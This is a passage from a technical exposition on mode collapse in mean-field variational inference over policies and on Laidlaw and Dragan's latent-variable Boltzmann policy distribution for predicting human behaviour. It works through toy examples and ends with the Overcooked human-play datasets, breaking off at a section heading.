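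*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose the target p is a mixture of two components, and two of the variables each have a dividing point that separates their values under one component from their values under the other. If q gave weight to both components, each variable would sometimes fall on one side of its dividing point and sometimes on the other. Because the variables are independent under q, their values would sometimes match different components. Such combinations have zero probability under p, so the divergence would be infinite. The best mean-field solution therefore has to lie wholly within one component. In the commuter example, this is the limit of very large β, where mismatches never occur.

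Sheng and colleagues' argument extends to continuous distributions whose components overlap slightly. It doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a better optimiser finds the collapsed solution more reliably. They also show that the best solution jumps as the weights of fully separated components change. If there are two components and each is a product distribution, the best solution matches the heavier one and ignores the other, however close their weights are, so it switches when the weights pass one half.

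Minimising KL(p‖q) instead makes q cover every mode, as *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) notes, but it loses the link between the choices. In the commuter example, the product distribution that minimises KL(p‖q) is uniform for every β, so it predicts a mismatch half the time even at β = 4. A product distribution can't represent the link while keeping both conventions, which is why minimising KL(q‖p) loses a convention.

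Whether collapse matters depends on what the observer wants to know. According to *Variational Inference*, one mode is enough when the modes differ only in how the analyst labelled the groups in the data. "Both left" and "both right" are also mirror images, and either one gives nearly the right average return (0.96 under the collapsed solution, compared with the exact value of 0.98). But the commuter behaves differently under each, so an observer who wants to predict which exit she takes needs both.

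### A version with nothing hidden

The commuter example isn't a Markov decision process, because the evening state leaves out which side the bicycle is on. If she could see the bicycle, the evening would split into two states with a separate choice in each, and her habits could no longer conflict in the same way. With full information and discounting, if two optimal policies reach the same state and act differently there, both actions are optimal. A person could then mix parts of the two policies without losing anything.

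Mean-field can still go wrong in that setting. For example, suppose a corridor has two cells, A on the left and B on the right, with an exit at each end. A person starts in either cell with equal probability, earns 1 for leaving, and has a discount factor very close to 1. Going to the nearest exit, always going left and always going right all return about 1. The fourth policy, going right in A and left in B, keeps the person moving between the cells forever and returns 0. At β = 10, each of the three good policies has probability one third, so in either cell the person takes the nearest exit with probability two thirds.

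The choices are linked because someone who walks away from the nearest exit in one cell will almost certainly take it in the other. Solving the mean-field equations for this corridor gives the same behaviour in both cells up to β = 5.9 and different behaviour above that. At β = 10 the person takes the nearest exit with probability 0.99 in one cell and 0.52 in the other, and the solver's starting point determines which cell gets which probability. The divergence is 0.40 nats. Collapse of this kind only requires that some combinations of actions do much worse than others. It can occur without two separate conventions, and when the person sees everything relevant.

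### Mixing the two solutions

The obvious fix in the commuter example is to keep both mean-field solutions and mix them using a latent variable c, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model uses the left-leaning solution if c = 0 and the right-leaning one if c = 1. The two choices are independent given c but dependent overall, because the morning's choice is evidence about c.

At β = 4, after seeing the commuter go left in the morning, the observer assigns probability 0.98 to c = 0. It predicts the left exit with probability 0.96, while the exact value is 0.98. The divergence falls from 0.672 to 0.012 nats.

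Lawrence and colleagues give the formula behind this improvement, following earlier work by Jaakkola and Jordan. In terms of the divergence, it is

KL(mixture‖p) = (weighted average of the components' divergences) − I(c; policy).

The last term is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about c on average. For the commuter it is 0.660 nats, close to the maximum of log 2, because the two solutions hardly overlap. If both runs of coordinate ascent start on the left, they return the same solution, so the mutual information is zero and mixing them gains nothing.

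The same thing happens at β = 2, where both mean-field solutions are m = 0. But the mixture family does better there if the observer fits the two components together. If the components have differences m and −m, the mixture's average of s₁s₂ is m². The average under the exact distribution is tanh(β/2), so setting m = √tanh(β/2) reproduces that distribution. This gives m = 0.87 at β = 2 and 0.98 at β = 4. *Variational Mixtures and Multi-Marginal Flow Matching* (Kviman, 2026) calls approximations fitted separately an ensemble and components fitted under a shared objective a mixture. An ensemble depends heavily on where each fit starts and on the best solutions for a single component. In the commuter example, every separate fit below the threshold gives m = 0, so an ensemble does no better than a single component.

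| β | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean-field solution | 0.120 | 0.434 | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| Two solutions, fitted separately and mixed | 0.120 | 0.434 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| Two components, fitted together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All entries are KL(q‖p) in nats.)

Lawrence and colleagues tested mixtures on 100 random networks of ten two-valued variables, small enough to compute every average exactly. The errors in the average products of pairs of variables, such as s₁s₂, fell steadily as they increased the number of components from one to ten. They also tried a learning problem very close to the commuter's, in which they fitted the weights of a two-variable network to two copies of "both up" and one of "both down". Learning was very unstable with plain mean-field, but with a two-component mixture it was almost indistinguishable from learning with exact calculations. This matters for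 reward inference because an approximation error there can also feed back into the parameters being learned.

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) warns that methods which minimise KL(q‖p) often find only a few modes even when the family can represent more. *Variational Boosting* (2016) builds a mixture up from a single component. Mixtures can also misestimate the probability of rare behaviour. At β = 4, the separately fitted mixture gives mismatches a probability of 4.2%, compared with the exact 1.8%. *Mixture Approximations to Bayesian Networks* (2013) compares its own kind of mixture with a combination of several mean-field solutions, and reports that inference with its mixture is reasonably precise except when the evidence is very unlikely under the model.

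Another fix is to change which variables the approximation treats as independent. Suppose the observer describes a policy by the morning's choice and by whether the evening's choice matches it. These two variables are independent under the exact distribution, so a mean-field approximation over them has no error at any β. Sheng and colleagues propose a continuous version of this idea, optimising a rotation of the variables along with the product distribution. For two equal normal distributions centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m), a rotation of 45 degrees makes the target an exact product. They leave a general remedy for more than two components to future work, and in a large decision problem nobody is likely to know the right coordinates in advance.

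### How many numbers each approximation needs

With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ deterministic policies. A full table has a probability for each policy, while a product has a separate action distribution for each state. A mixture of M products has M sets of these distributions, plus M − 1 numbers for the component weights.

| | Free parameters | Commuter (n = 2, k = 2) | Taxi-driver grid (n = 500, k = 6) |
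|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | kⁿ − 1 | 3 | about 10³⁸⁹ |
| Product over states | n(k − 1) | 2 | 2,500 |
| Mixture of M products | Mn(k − 1) + M − 1 | 5 for M = 2 | 5,001 for M = 2 |

In the commuter example, the mixture is larger than the full table. A mixture becomes useful when the full table is impossible to store, as in the taxi-driver grid, where adding a second component only doubles the size of the approximation.

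The difficulty is the number of components needed. Suppose a person has ten unrelated habits, each a pair of linked choices like the commuter's. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of conventions, and a mixture with one component for each needs 21,503 parameters for 20 choice points. A mixture of M components can reduce the divergence of the best single product by at most log M, because the mutual information can't exceed log M and no component can have a lower divergence than that product. At β = 4 the ten pairs have a mean-field gap of 6.72 nats, so the best two-component mixture still has a gap of at least 6.03 nats.

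The limit of log M is small for ten habits but not for one. For a single pair at β = 4, a reduction of less than 0.69 nats removes almost all the error and returns the first predicted probability of a left exit from 0.98 to 0.50.

Ten separate latent variables, one for each habit, need only 50 parameters, far fewer than 1,024 components would need. The total gap is only 0.12 nats, even when the components are fitted separately. *Incorporating Expressive Graphical Models in Variational Approximations* (2013) develops the general approach of adding hidden variables to the approximation that don't appear in the original model. The observer still has to know which choices belong to which habit. In Laidlaw and Dragan's model, the return determines which choices are linked, and the links can involve any of the states. Their neural network replaces the binary variables with a continuous latent vector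 and learns from the reward how each part of the vector affects the actions in every state.

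## A neural network that represents many policies at once

A mixture recovers the commuter's bicycle habit because her morning and evening choices both depend on one hidden variable. Laidlaw and Dragan extend this idea to problems with far more states. They replace the two-valued variable with a latent vector z, a list of up to 1,000 random numbers, and use a neural network to turn each z into a complete policy. They train the network before using any data on human behaviour, with only the reward function and a simulator of the environment.

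### From a random vector to a policy

The network f takes a state s and a latent vector z, and outputs a probability for each action:

π(· | s) = f(s, z), with z ~ N(0, I)

The entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Drawing z once and keeping it fixed gives one policy, so random draws of z give a distribution over policies, q(π). Training adjusts the network's weights θ to bring q close to the Boltzmann policy distribution.

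As in the mixture, choices in different states are independent given z but generally dependent when z is unknown. In the bicycle example, one latent number can represent both conventions. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−wz)) in both the morning and the evening, with w very large. Positive values of z then produce "both left" and negative values produce "both right". At β = 4, this q has a divergence of 0.018 nats from the exact distribution, compared with 0.672 for the best product distribution. The remaining divergence arises because the network never produces the mismatched policies, which have a probability of 1.8% under the exact distribution.

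Feeding z directly into the network made training slow and unstable, so Laidlaw and Dragan added an attention mechanism that lets the network use different parts of z in different states. The network computes a matrix of weights W from its internal description of the state, with m rows and one column for each entry of z. The weights in each row are positive and sum to 1, so each of the m numbers in Wz is a weighted average of the entries of z. The network joins these numbers to its description of the state and passes the result through its remaining layers.

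If two states have weight rows w and w′, the correlation between their weighted averages is w · w′ / (|w| |w′|). This is 1 if both rows put all their weight on the same entry of z, and 0 if they use entirely different entries. The network can therefore link behaviour in some states and leave it independent in others, and it learns these links during training. The weights have to be concentrated on a few entries, because an even average of 1,000 entries has a standard deviation of only 0.03 and would barely change from one z to the next.

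For a given z, a network also tends to output similar action probabilities in states with similar descriptions. The base measure does not account for similarity between states, so this tendency comes from the approximation rather than from the distribution being approximated.

### The objective

Training minimises KL(q‖p), where p is the Boltzmann policy distribution. Take all densities relative to the base measure μ, so that p(π) = exp(βJ(π))/Z. Then

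KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(π) ] − β E_q[ J(π) ] + log Z.

The normaliser Z is an average over every possible policy and nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the reward, the environment, β and the base measure. All of these are fixed when the reward is known, so log Z is the same for every setting of the network's weights and drops out of the optimisation. (It wouldn't drop out of a comparison between candidate rewards, because each has its own Z.) Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

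β E_q[ J(π) ] + H(q), where H(q) = −E_q[ log q(π) ] is the entropy.

The first term favours policies with a high return, and the second, the entropy term, favours a wide range of policies. Without the entropy term, the best q would put all its weight on optimal policies.

The first term is easy to estimate by drawing latent vectors, running the policies and adding up the rewards. The entropy is much harder because it requires q(π), the density of the policies that the network produces. Computing this density at one policy requires knowing every z that produces the policy and how strongly the network stretches or compresses the space around each z. An ordinary network has no inverse that would provide this information.

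### Estimating the entropy with a classifier

Laidlaw and Dragan first rewrite the entropy as a divergence. Let M be the total mass of μ, and let p_base = μ/M be the base measure scaled to a probability distribution. A density relative to μ is the density relative to p_base divided by M, so

H(q) = log M − KL(q‖p_base).

The constant log M doesn't affect the optimisation, so maximising the entropy means keeping q close to the base distribution p_base. The concentration α enters the objective through p_base. The density of q is still unknown, but sampling from both distributions takes little compute. A draw from q needs one latent vector, and a draw from p_base needs one Dirichlet vector for each state.

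With samples from both, a classifier can estimate the divergence. The classifier, or discriminator, assigns each policy a score d(π). Training minimises the logistic loss

E_q[ log(1 + e^(−d(π))) ] + E_base[ log(1 + e^(d(π))) ],

which rewards high scores for policies from q and low scores for policies from the base distribution. If the discriminator is flexible enough, it can choose the best score for each policy separately. For one policy the loss is q log(1 + e^(−d)) + p_base log(1 + e^d). Its derivative with respect to d is

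(−q + p_base e^d) / (1 + e^d),

which is zero when e^d = q/p_base. The loss is convex in d, so this is the minimum:

d⋆(π) = log( q(π) / p_base(π) )

The average of d⋆ over policies from q is KL(q‖p_base) by definition. Substituting it into the objective leaves

maximise E_q[ β J(π) − d(π) ].

In this formula, d⋆ itself depends on the network's weights. *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions* (Huszár, 2017) shows that an optimiser can ignore this dependence when it takes a gradient step. The extra term in the gradient, E_q[∂ log q/∂θ] = ∫ ∂q/∂θ dμ, is zero because q always integrates to 1. The optimiser can therefore hold the discriminator fixed while it updates the policy network, and then retrain the discriminator.

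In the bicycle example at β = 4, the base distribution gives each of the four policies probability 0.25. If q has reached the exact distribution, each matching policy has probability 0.491 and each mismatched one has 0.009. Their ideal scores are log(0.491/0.25) = 0.675 and log(0.009/0.25) = −3.325. These differ by 4, which is β times the difference in return, so βJ − d equals 3.325 for all four policies. In general, when q matches the target, d equals βJ plus a constant, and shifting probability toward any policy gives no further improvement.

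Huszár notices the same pattern in ordinary Bayesian inference and suggests building the known part of the score into the discriminator, so that it only has to learn the rest. The equivalent here would be a discriminator that starts from an estimate of βJ.

### The training loop

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected, and limits how far the policy moves in each update. Laidlaw and Dragan combine it with the discriminator as follows:

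1. Draw a set of latent vectors z₁, …, z_M.
2. Run the policy f(·, zᵢ) for each one, keeping zᵢ fixed for the whole episode, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Collect short sequences of states and actions from these policies and from policies drawn from the base distribution.
4. Update the discriminator on the two sets of sequences, using the logistic loss.
5. Hold the discriminator fixed. Use PPO to estimate the gradient of βJ, backpropagate through the discriminator for the gradient of −d, and update the policy network.
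6. Repeat from step 1.

Reinforcement learning programmers often add a bonus for randomness in each action. Laidlaw and Dragan set this bonus to zero because the discriminator already encourages diversity. They use a bonus with a weight of 0.1 to train the Boltzmann-rational comparison policy.

They apply the method to a small gridworld and to the cooking game Overcooked. The main settings that differ are these:

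| | Gridworld | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 2 | 1,000 |
| Rows of attention weights, m | 4 | 10 |
| Time steps per batch | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The temperature 1/β is 0.1, so β = 10, and the main experiments use α = 0.2. In Overcooked, 100 latent dimensions left too little flexibility to capture human behaviour. The batches, at 100,000 steps each, need to be large because the network has to learn an effectively infinite population of policies. The published training command in Laidlaw and Dragan's code draws 250 latent vectors per batch. Each batch contains 250 episodes of 400 steps, so each sampled policy gets about one episode before the next update. The paper lists 500 batches, or 50 million steps. The command sets 2,000 batches, but the prediction examples in the same code load a checkpoint from batch 500.

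Training in Overcooked begins with an auxiliary reward for partial progress, such as putting an onion in a pot. This reward fades to zero over the first 20 million steps, and the last 30 million steps use the real reward alone. Both players share a z in each episode, so a habit's weight depends on how well it works with a partner who has the same z. A habit that only works with a different kind of partner would get too little weight.

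### The apple-picking gridworld

In the gridworld, an agent repeatedly walks to an apple tree in the upper right corner, picks an apple and carries it to a basket in the lower left. An obstacle stands between the tree and the basket, and the agent can pass it on either side. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network with two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂. After training, z₂ controlled which side the agent took on the way to the tree, and z₁ controlled which side it took on the way back.

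These habits emerged without labels because going round on either side earns a good return and the entropy term favours policies that differ. The two habits are unrelated, and one latent number for each is enough to cover all four combinations. Luck or architecture partly explains why each number controls a single habit. The objective depends only on the resulting distribution over policies, and a different network could produce the same distribution with each habit depending on both numbers.

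Laidlaw and Dragan then tested predictions on simulated people. Each person has a usual direction for the outward trip and one for the return trip, and follows them with a fixed probability called consistency. At a consistency of 1, the person always takes the usual direction, and at 0.5, the direction is random on every trip. The observer updates its beliefs about z from the actions so far and predicts the next one. The score is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the action taken), so lower is better.

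The Boltzmann policy distribution did better than Boltzmann rationality at every level of consistency, and did especially well for the most consistent people. This is expected, because an observer who doesn't know a person's usual direction loses log 2 = 0.69 nats on each choice of direction. If the observer knows it, the average loss falls to 0.33 nats at a consistency of 0.9 and to zero at 1.

At 0.5 there is no habitual direction to learn, so the advantage needs another explanation. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that their simulated people always walk straight to the tree and back, even when they choose a side at random. The policy distribution learns that they never turn round halfway, whereas Boltzmann rationality keeps giving that some probability. The test shows that the method can find and use the kind of habits it was designed for, but it isn't evidence about real people, whose habits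 may change or may not fit two options.

### What a discriminator can measure from ten actions

The derivation assumes that the discriminator scores whole policies. In Overcooked, a whole policy is too large to use as input, so Laidlaw and Dragan give the discriminator a sequence of ten states and the action taken in each. A transformer, a neural network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another, combines the ten state-action pairs into one score. Longer sequences made training unstable because the discriminator could too easily distinguish the network's policies from random ones.

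Ten pairs show only part of a policy. If both sets of sequences come from the same sampling process, the divergence between the sequences cannot exceed the divergence between the policies, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the commuter always follows one of the two bicycle conventions, each with probability one half. The divergence from the base distribution is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A discriminator that receives only one choice at a time estimates this divergence as zero, because left and right are equally likely in both distributions and it needs both choices to detect the link between them.

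With ten such habits spread over 20 states, the true divergence is 6.93 nats. A random selection of ten states contains both states of only 2.4 habits on average, so even a perfect discriminator would estimate the divergence at about 1.64 nats. The entropy estimate would then be too high, and training would push the network too weakly to diversify. If the estimated divergence were a quarter of the true value throughout training, the network would fit the distribution for a β four times the intended value.

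The sequences also carry limited information about α. Under the base distribution, the first action in any state is equally likely to be any of Overcooked's six actions, whatever the value of α. Only repeat visits to a state are informative, because on the second visit the person repeats the first action with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 6α), which is 0.55 at α = 0.2 and 0.29 at α = 1. The network evidently picks up some of this information, since Laidlaw and Dragan found that past actions were more informative at the lower α.

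A more basic problem is that the divergence between whole policies may be infinite. A policy for six actions has five free probabilities in each state, so with more than 200 states the space of policies has more than 1,000 dimensions. A network with 1,000 latent numbers can represent only a set of policies with zero volume in that space, so its distribution has no density relative to p_base, although Laidlaw and Dragan's derivation assumes one. The estimate stays finite with short sequences of actions. In practice, the network therefore optimises return against a divergence between ten-step samples rather than the divergence in the original objective.

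### Instability and inaccurate estimates

Laidlaw and Dragan report that training tends to be unstable with their method, a well-known problem with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which similarly train an image generator against a discriminator. Following earlier work on GANs, they reduced the instability by setting the momentum term of their optimiser, Adam, to 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9. Momentum determines how much of each update carries over from earlier ones, so a lower value lets the network respond faster when the discriminator changes.

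Part of the difficulty is in estimating density ratios. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) finds that classifiers usually estimate them well when the divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, and are often severely inaccurate above that. More data helps very little, because the error falls only linearly as the sample size grows exponentially. A sequence of ten actions in ten different states, with six options each, can diverge from the base distribution by at most 10 log 6 = 17.9 nats, ignoring any information in the states themselves. The classifier may therefore stay within its accurate range because the sequences are short, but short sequences miss most of the policy.

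The two sets of policies also stay far apart no matter how well training goes, because the base distribution consists of aimless policies while the target favours policies that earn reward. Huszár warns that such a lack of overlap can slow training. *Kernel Implicit Variational Inference* (2017) adds that the estimates are noisy, because q changes at every iteration and the classifier learns only from samples.

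An inaccurate estimate can still be a useful training signal. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) tested this with normal distributions, where the true divergence is known. The classifier's estimate was wrong at every dimension tested, but minimising it still reduced the true divergence in one and ten dimensions. So the discriminator may move the network towards the target without showing how close it is. Good predictions of human players would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show how close it is either.

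### How the choice of β affects the result

Laidlaw and Dragan set 1/β to 0.1 because it was the highest temperature that didn't drive returns close to zero during training, so the value isn't an estimate of how rational people are.

A collapse in returns needn't be a training failure. Suppose a task pays 1 to a deterministic policy that makes the right choice in ten states, with six actions in each, and 0 to any other policy. Only one policy in 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, succeeds. The Boltzmann policy distribution gives success a probability of

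1 / (1 + (6¹⁰ − 1) e^(−β)),

which is 5% at β = 15 and 96% at β = 21. Below this range, the sheer number of useless policies outweighs the reward. An analyst who raises β until the returns look reasonable is partly compensating for the base measure.

### Later alternatives to the discriminator

Tolpin builds deterministic policies one state at a time and draws each action from known probabilities, so he does not need a discriminator. His algorithm, variational sequential Monte Carlo, runs ten partial policies, or particles, side by side. Each particle draws an action from a network's probabilities the first time it reaches a state, and reuses that action on later visits. Particles that collect more reward gain weight, and the algorithm copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. The average weights give an estimate of the normaliser, and training adjusts the network to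 raise the expected logarithm of that estimate.

The particles must also share random outcomes, so two that take the same action on the same visit to a state move to the same next state. Tolpin tested this rule in a small grid where the agent could slip into a swamp. Without the rule, the agent often took the short path to the goal, which ran beside the swamp. With it, the agent mostly stepped away from the swamp first.

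However, the trained network outputs action probabilities from the state alone, and Tolpin's agent samples from them as it acts. This is a mean-field approximation over states, so it loses the correlations between actions in different states that Laidlaw and Dragan's latent vector keeps. The method was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the easiest version of a driving task with flat tyres, the agent succeeded 47% of the time with the original rewards and 57% when Tolpin divided them by five, which is equivalent to lowering β. A higher β should generally favour better policies, so the success rate was probably lower with the original rewards because a very concentrated distribution is hard to fit.

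Other recent work makes entropy easier to compute for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random vector. *GenPO* (2025) uses an invertible network, so it can calculate an action's exact probability and estimate the entropy without bias. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) maximises a lower bound that requires only the entropy of a normal distribution. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes methods that compute the entropy from the divergence of a flow, which measures how much the flow expands or compresses space.

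All of these concern the entropy of actions in a given state, which is different from the entropy of a distribution over policies. If a commuter tosses a coin every morning, her actions have high entropy, but an observer who knows she does this has no uncertainty about her policy. Laidlaw and Dragan need the opposite, a distribution over policies that are each fairly predictable but differ from one another.

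*Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025) offers an idea that might transfer more easily. An optimiser can raise the entropy using only the entropy's gradient, which can be computed from the score (the gradient of the log density). A diffusion model already approximates the score, so there is no need to estimate the density. Huszár proposed a similar approach in 2017 that uses a network trained to remove noise. He expected it to work better than a discriminator when the two distributions are very different, as they are here. However, his method estimates the gradient for a slightly blurred distribution.

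Another option is to choose a distribution with a known density. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) puts an independent normal distribution on each weight of a policy network. It estimates the gradient of the expected return by sampling whole policies and weighting the gradient of each policy's log density by its return. If the base distribution is also normal, the divergence has an exact formula. Choices in different states can still be linked even though the weights are independent, because one weight affects choices in many states. But the base measure is a distribution over weights instead of action probabilities. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) warns that naive sampling of weights tends to produce policies that behave alike and often don't explore. It selects the most novel policies and trains a generative model on them, which improves coverage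 but changes the base measure again.

Methods for finding diverse skills also use latent variables. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) learns behaviour patterns that a latent variable can distinguish, then fine-tunes each one for success at the task. *Trajectory First* (2025) trains a set of different policies under the constraint that each stays close to optimal. Both could reveal habits that a single optimal policy misses. However, neither objective makes a policy's probability proportional to exp(βJ), and fine-tuning each pattern to its optimum removes mistakes that a model of human behaviour must include.

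Langevin sampling needs neither the entropy nor the normaliser. It repeatedly moves a sample uphill on the log density and adds random noise. *Control-Gibbs Distribution* (2026) analyses this method and applies it to sequences of controls, partly to capture variation in human behaviour. A fixed sequence isn't a policy, because it doesn't specify what a person would do in other states. The same procedure could in principle run on the weights of a policy network, but every step would need a new estimate of the gradient of the return, and each distinct habit would need a separate run.

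## Predicting Overcooked players by mean-field inference and by a transformer

The trained policy network f(s, z) represents the range of policies that people might follow. To predict a particular person, the observer has to work out which latent vectors z fit that person's actions so far. Let h be the history of states and actions up to the current state s. The posterior predictive is

p(a | h) = ∫ f(a | s, z) p(z | h) dz, where p(z | h) ∝ N(z; 0, I) ∏ₜ f(aₜ | sₜ, z).

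The product is easy to evaluate for any one z, but the integral over z has up to 1,000 dimensions and no closed form. Laidlaw and Dragan try two approximations. One fits a mean-field posterior over z to each player during the game. The other amortises inference by training a transformer on simulated play, before any game, to predict the next action directly.

### Mean-field inference over the latent vector

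The mean-field method gives each entry of z its own normal distribution:

q(z) = ∏ᵢ N(zᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Mean-field inference here treats the entries of z as independent. Choices in different states stay linked, because one entry can affect the policy in many states. This assumption is much milder than independence between states, which failed to capture the commuter's bicycle habit.

The observer chooses the means and standard deviations that maximise

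ELBO = E_q[ Σₜ log f(aₜ | sₜ, z) ] − ½ Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ² ).

The first term favours latent vectors whose policies would probably have produced the observed actions. The second is the KL divergence from q to the standard normal prior, which can be computed exactly. The observer estimates the first term by drawing values of z from q and running them through the policy network, then backpropagates to μ and σ while keeping the network's weights fixed.

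Every new action changes the posterior, and a full optimisation at each step of a long game would take a lot of computation. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore start each fit from the previous step's μ and σ, and they found that one gradient step per timestep was then enough. They average f(a | s, z) over draws from q to get the prediction.

### A Gaussian on one side of a two-sided posterior

A product of Gaussians has a single peak, so it can't represent a posterior with two. Suppose the network for the apple-picking gridworld has one latent number, z. It sends the agent left on the outward trip if |z| exceeds 0.674 and left on the return trip if z is positive, and the agent follows each rule 99% of the time. Before any observation, z is standard normal, so each condition holds half the time and the agent goes left on each trip with probability one half.

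The observer now sees one outward trip to the left. The posterior has a peak on each side, above 0.674 and below −0.674, with very little in between. The two sides are equally likely, so the exact probability of returning left is 0.5.

Maximising the ELBO numerically gives a Gaussian with μ = 1.32 and σ = 0.41, or its mirror image, with an ELBO of −1.62. The best Gaussian centred on zero has an ELBO of −1.82, because a third of its weight falls in the middle, where the outward trip should have gone right. The log evidence is −0.69, so the better solution has a KL divergence of 0.93 nats from the posterior. The right-hand Gaussian puts 99.9% of its weight on positive z and predicts a left return with probability 0.99, but half of the people with this history will return right. The mean-field observer's average loss on the return choice is therefore 2.28 nats, compared with 0.69 for exact prediction.

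The warm start can make the mistake last. If the person returns right, the exact posterior moves to the left-hand peak. But the right-hand Gaussian has almost no weight on negative z, so the new observation pulls μ down with a gradient of only 0.025. The prior and the first observation already pull in opposite directions with gradients of about 1.3 each. One step therefore leaves the Gaussian almost where it was, while a fresh start from μ = 0 would move to the correct side. (A network whose action probabilities change smoothly with z would give a stronger pull, so this is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for Overcooked.)

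Collapse also depends on how consistently the policies follow the rules. If they do so 95% of the time, the Gaussian centred on zero has the higher ELBO after one outward trip, and the prediction stays at the correct 0.5. More evidence can then make the approximation worse. After a second outward trip to the left, a one-sided Gaussian has the higher ELBO, even though the exact prediction is still 0.5.

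The two habits in this example are independent, and an equally good network could use one latent number for each. Mean-field inference would then predict the return trip correctly. The training objective doesn't favour either network, so the accuracy of mean-field inference depends partly on how the network happens to encode habits in z.

### Mean-field can also be too unsure

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field approximations, which statisticians usually describe as overconfident, can be underconfident in their predictions. In Bayesian linear regression with a spherical prior, the mean-field posterior has too little variance over the parameters as a whole, but its average predictive variance is at least as large as the exact posterior's for inputs distributed like the training data.

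The same thing can happen with a habit that depends on many latent numbers. Let the habit's strength be u = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/√n, and let each observation be a reading of u with a noise variance of 1. The variance of u starts at 1, and after 100 readings the exact posterior variance is 1/101, or about 0.01. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 100/n), which is 0.09 for n = 10 and 0.91 for n = 1,000. With n = 1,000, the mean-field observer is almost as uncertain about the habit's strength after 100 readings as before them.

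The readings determine the sum but not the individual entries. Under the exact posterior, an entry that is too high comes with others that are too low, so the errors cancel in the sum, whereas under a product distribution the errors are independent and don't cancel. Odgers and colleagues describe a similar extreme case in which the mean-field posterior doesn't reduce the predictive variance below the prior's. They suggest using a narrower, "cold" posterior, whose predictions on familiar inputs are closer to the exact ones. For unfamiliar inputs, they find that widening the posterior works better.

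The policy network in Overcooked takes weighted averages of the entries of z, so both errors are possible. If the weights are spread over many entries, the observer learns too slowly. If different values of z produce the same observed behaviour, the observer can become too sure of one of them. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute mean-field's weaker predictions to the restricted form of the posterior. That explanation is consistent with either error, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two errors.

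### Training a transformer on simulated players

The amortised method predicts actions without representing the posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan draw 50,000 latent vectors and record one game played by each resulting policy. They train a three-layer transformer to predict each action in these games. At every step the transformer receives the previous state, the previous action and the current state, and it can draw on everything earlier in the game. Including the previous state helps it connect an action with the situation in which the player took it. They also train an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. They use no human data to train either network.

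The training loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log g(a | h), where g(a | h) is the probability that the network gives to the action actually taken. Among all simulated games that reach history h, the next action is a with some frequency p(a | h). The average loss at h is therefore

−Σₐ p(a | h) log g(a | h) = H(p) + KL(p‖g),

where H(p) is the entropy of the next action and p and g are both taken at h. The network can't change H(p), and the divergence is zero only when g(a | h) = p(a | h). The simulation first draws z from the prior and then draws actions from f, so averaging over the values of z that could have led to h gives

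p(a | h) = ∫ f(a | s, z) p(z | h) dz.

This is the posterior predictive, so a network that minimises cross-entropy on the simulated games learns to output it without receiving z. For example, if 50,000 simulated people play the apple-picking game above, about 25,000 go left on the outward trip, and about half of those return left. A network that learns this frequency predicts a 0.5 probability of returning left, regardless of how the policy network encodes the two habits.

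The loss also minimises KL(p‖q). With mean-field families, minimising in this direction kept both habits but lost the link between them. The transformer avoids that problem because it predicts each action given everything before it, and such predictions can represent any dependence between actions. Margossian and Blei's result that amortisation can't do better than mean-field inference doesn't apply either, because it concerns networks that output a factorised posterior.

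The argument assumes unlimited simulated games and a network flexible enough to fit them. Two games of several hundred steps will almost never be identical, so in practice the transformer has to generalise from similar histories. The argument also does not cover histories that simulated players never produce, and real people may well produce some.

### The game and its recordings

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked and collected the human games for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which gives both players 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of them, or do nothing.

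The kitchens test different kinds of coordination. Laidlaw and Dragan use three of the original five:

- Cramped Room is small, so players easily block each other.
- In Coordination Ring, players have to travel between two corners of a circular corridor without getting in each other's way.
- In Forced Coordination, neither player can deliver a soup alone, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other.

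Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, or about 18,000 timesteps. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses these recordings, with 19 games in Cramped Room (five reserved for testing), 18 in Coordination Ring (five for testing) and 12 in Forced Coordination (three for testing). Each game lasts about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. The recordings contain many actions but few people, so a result can depend a lot on the habits of a handful of pairs.

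The game also changed after the recordings. Soup originally started cooking by itself, but players now have to start it by interacting with the pot. Laidlaw and Dragan inserted these interactions into the recorded games where players would have needed them.

### How well each method predicted people

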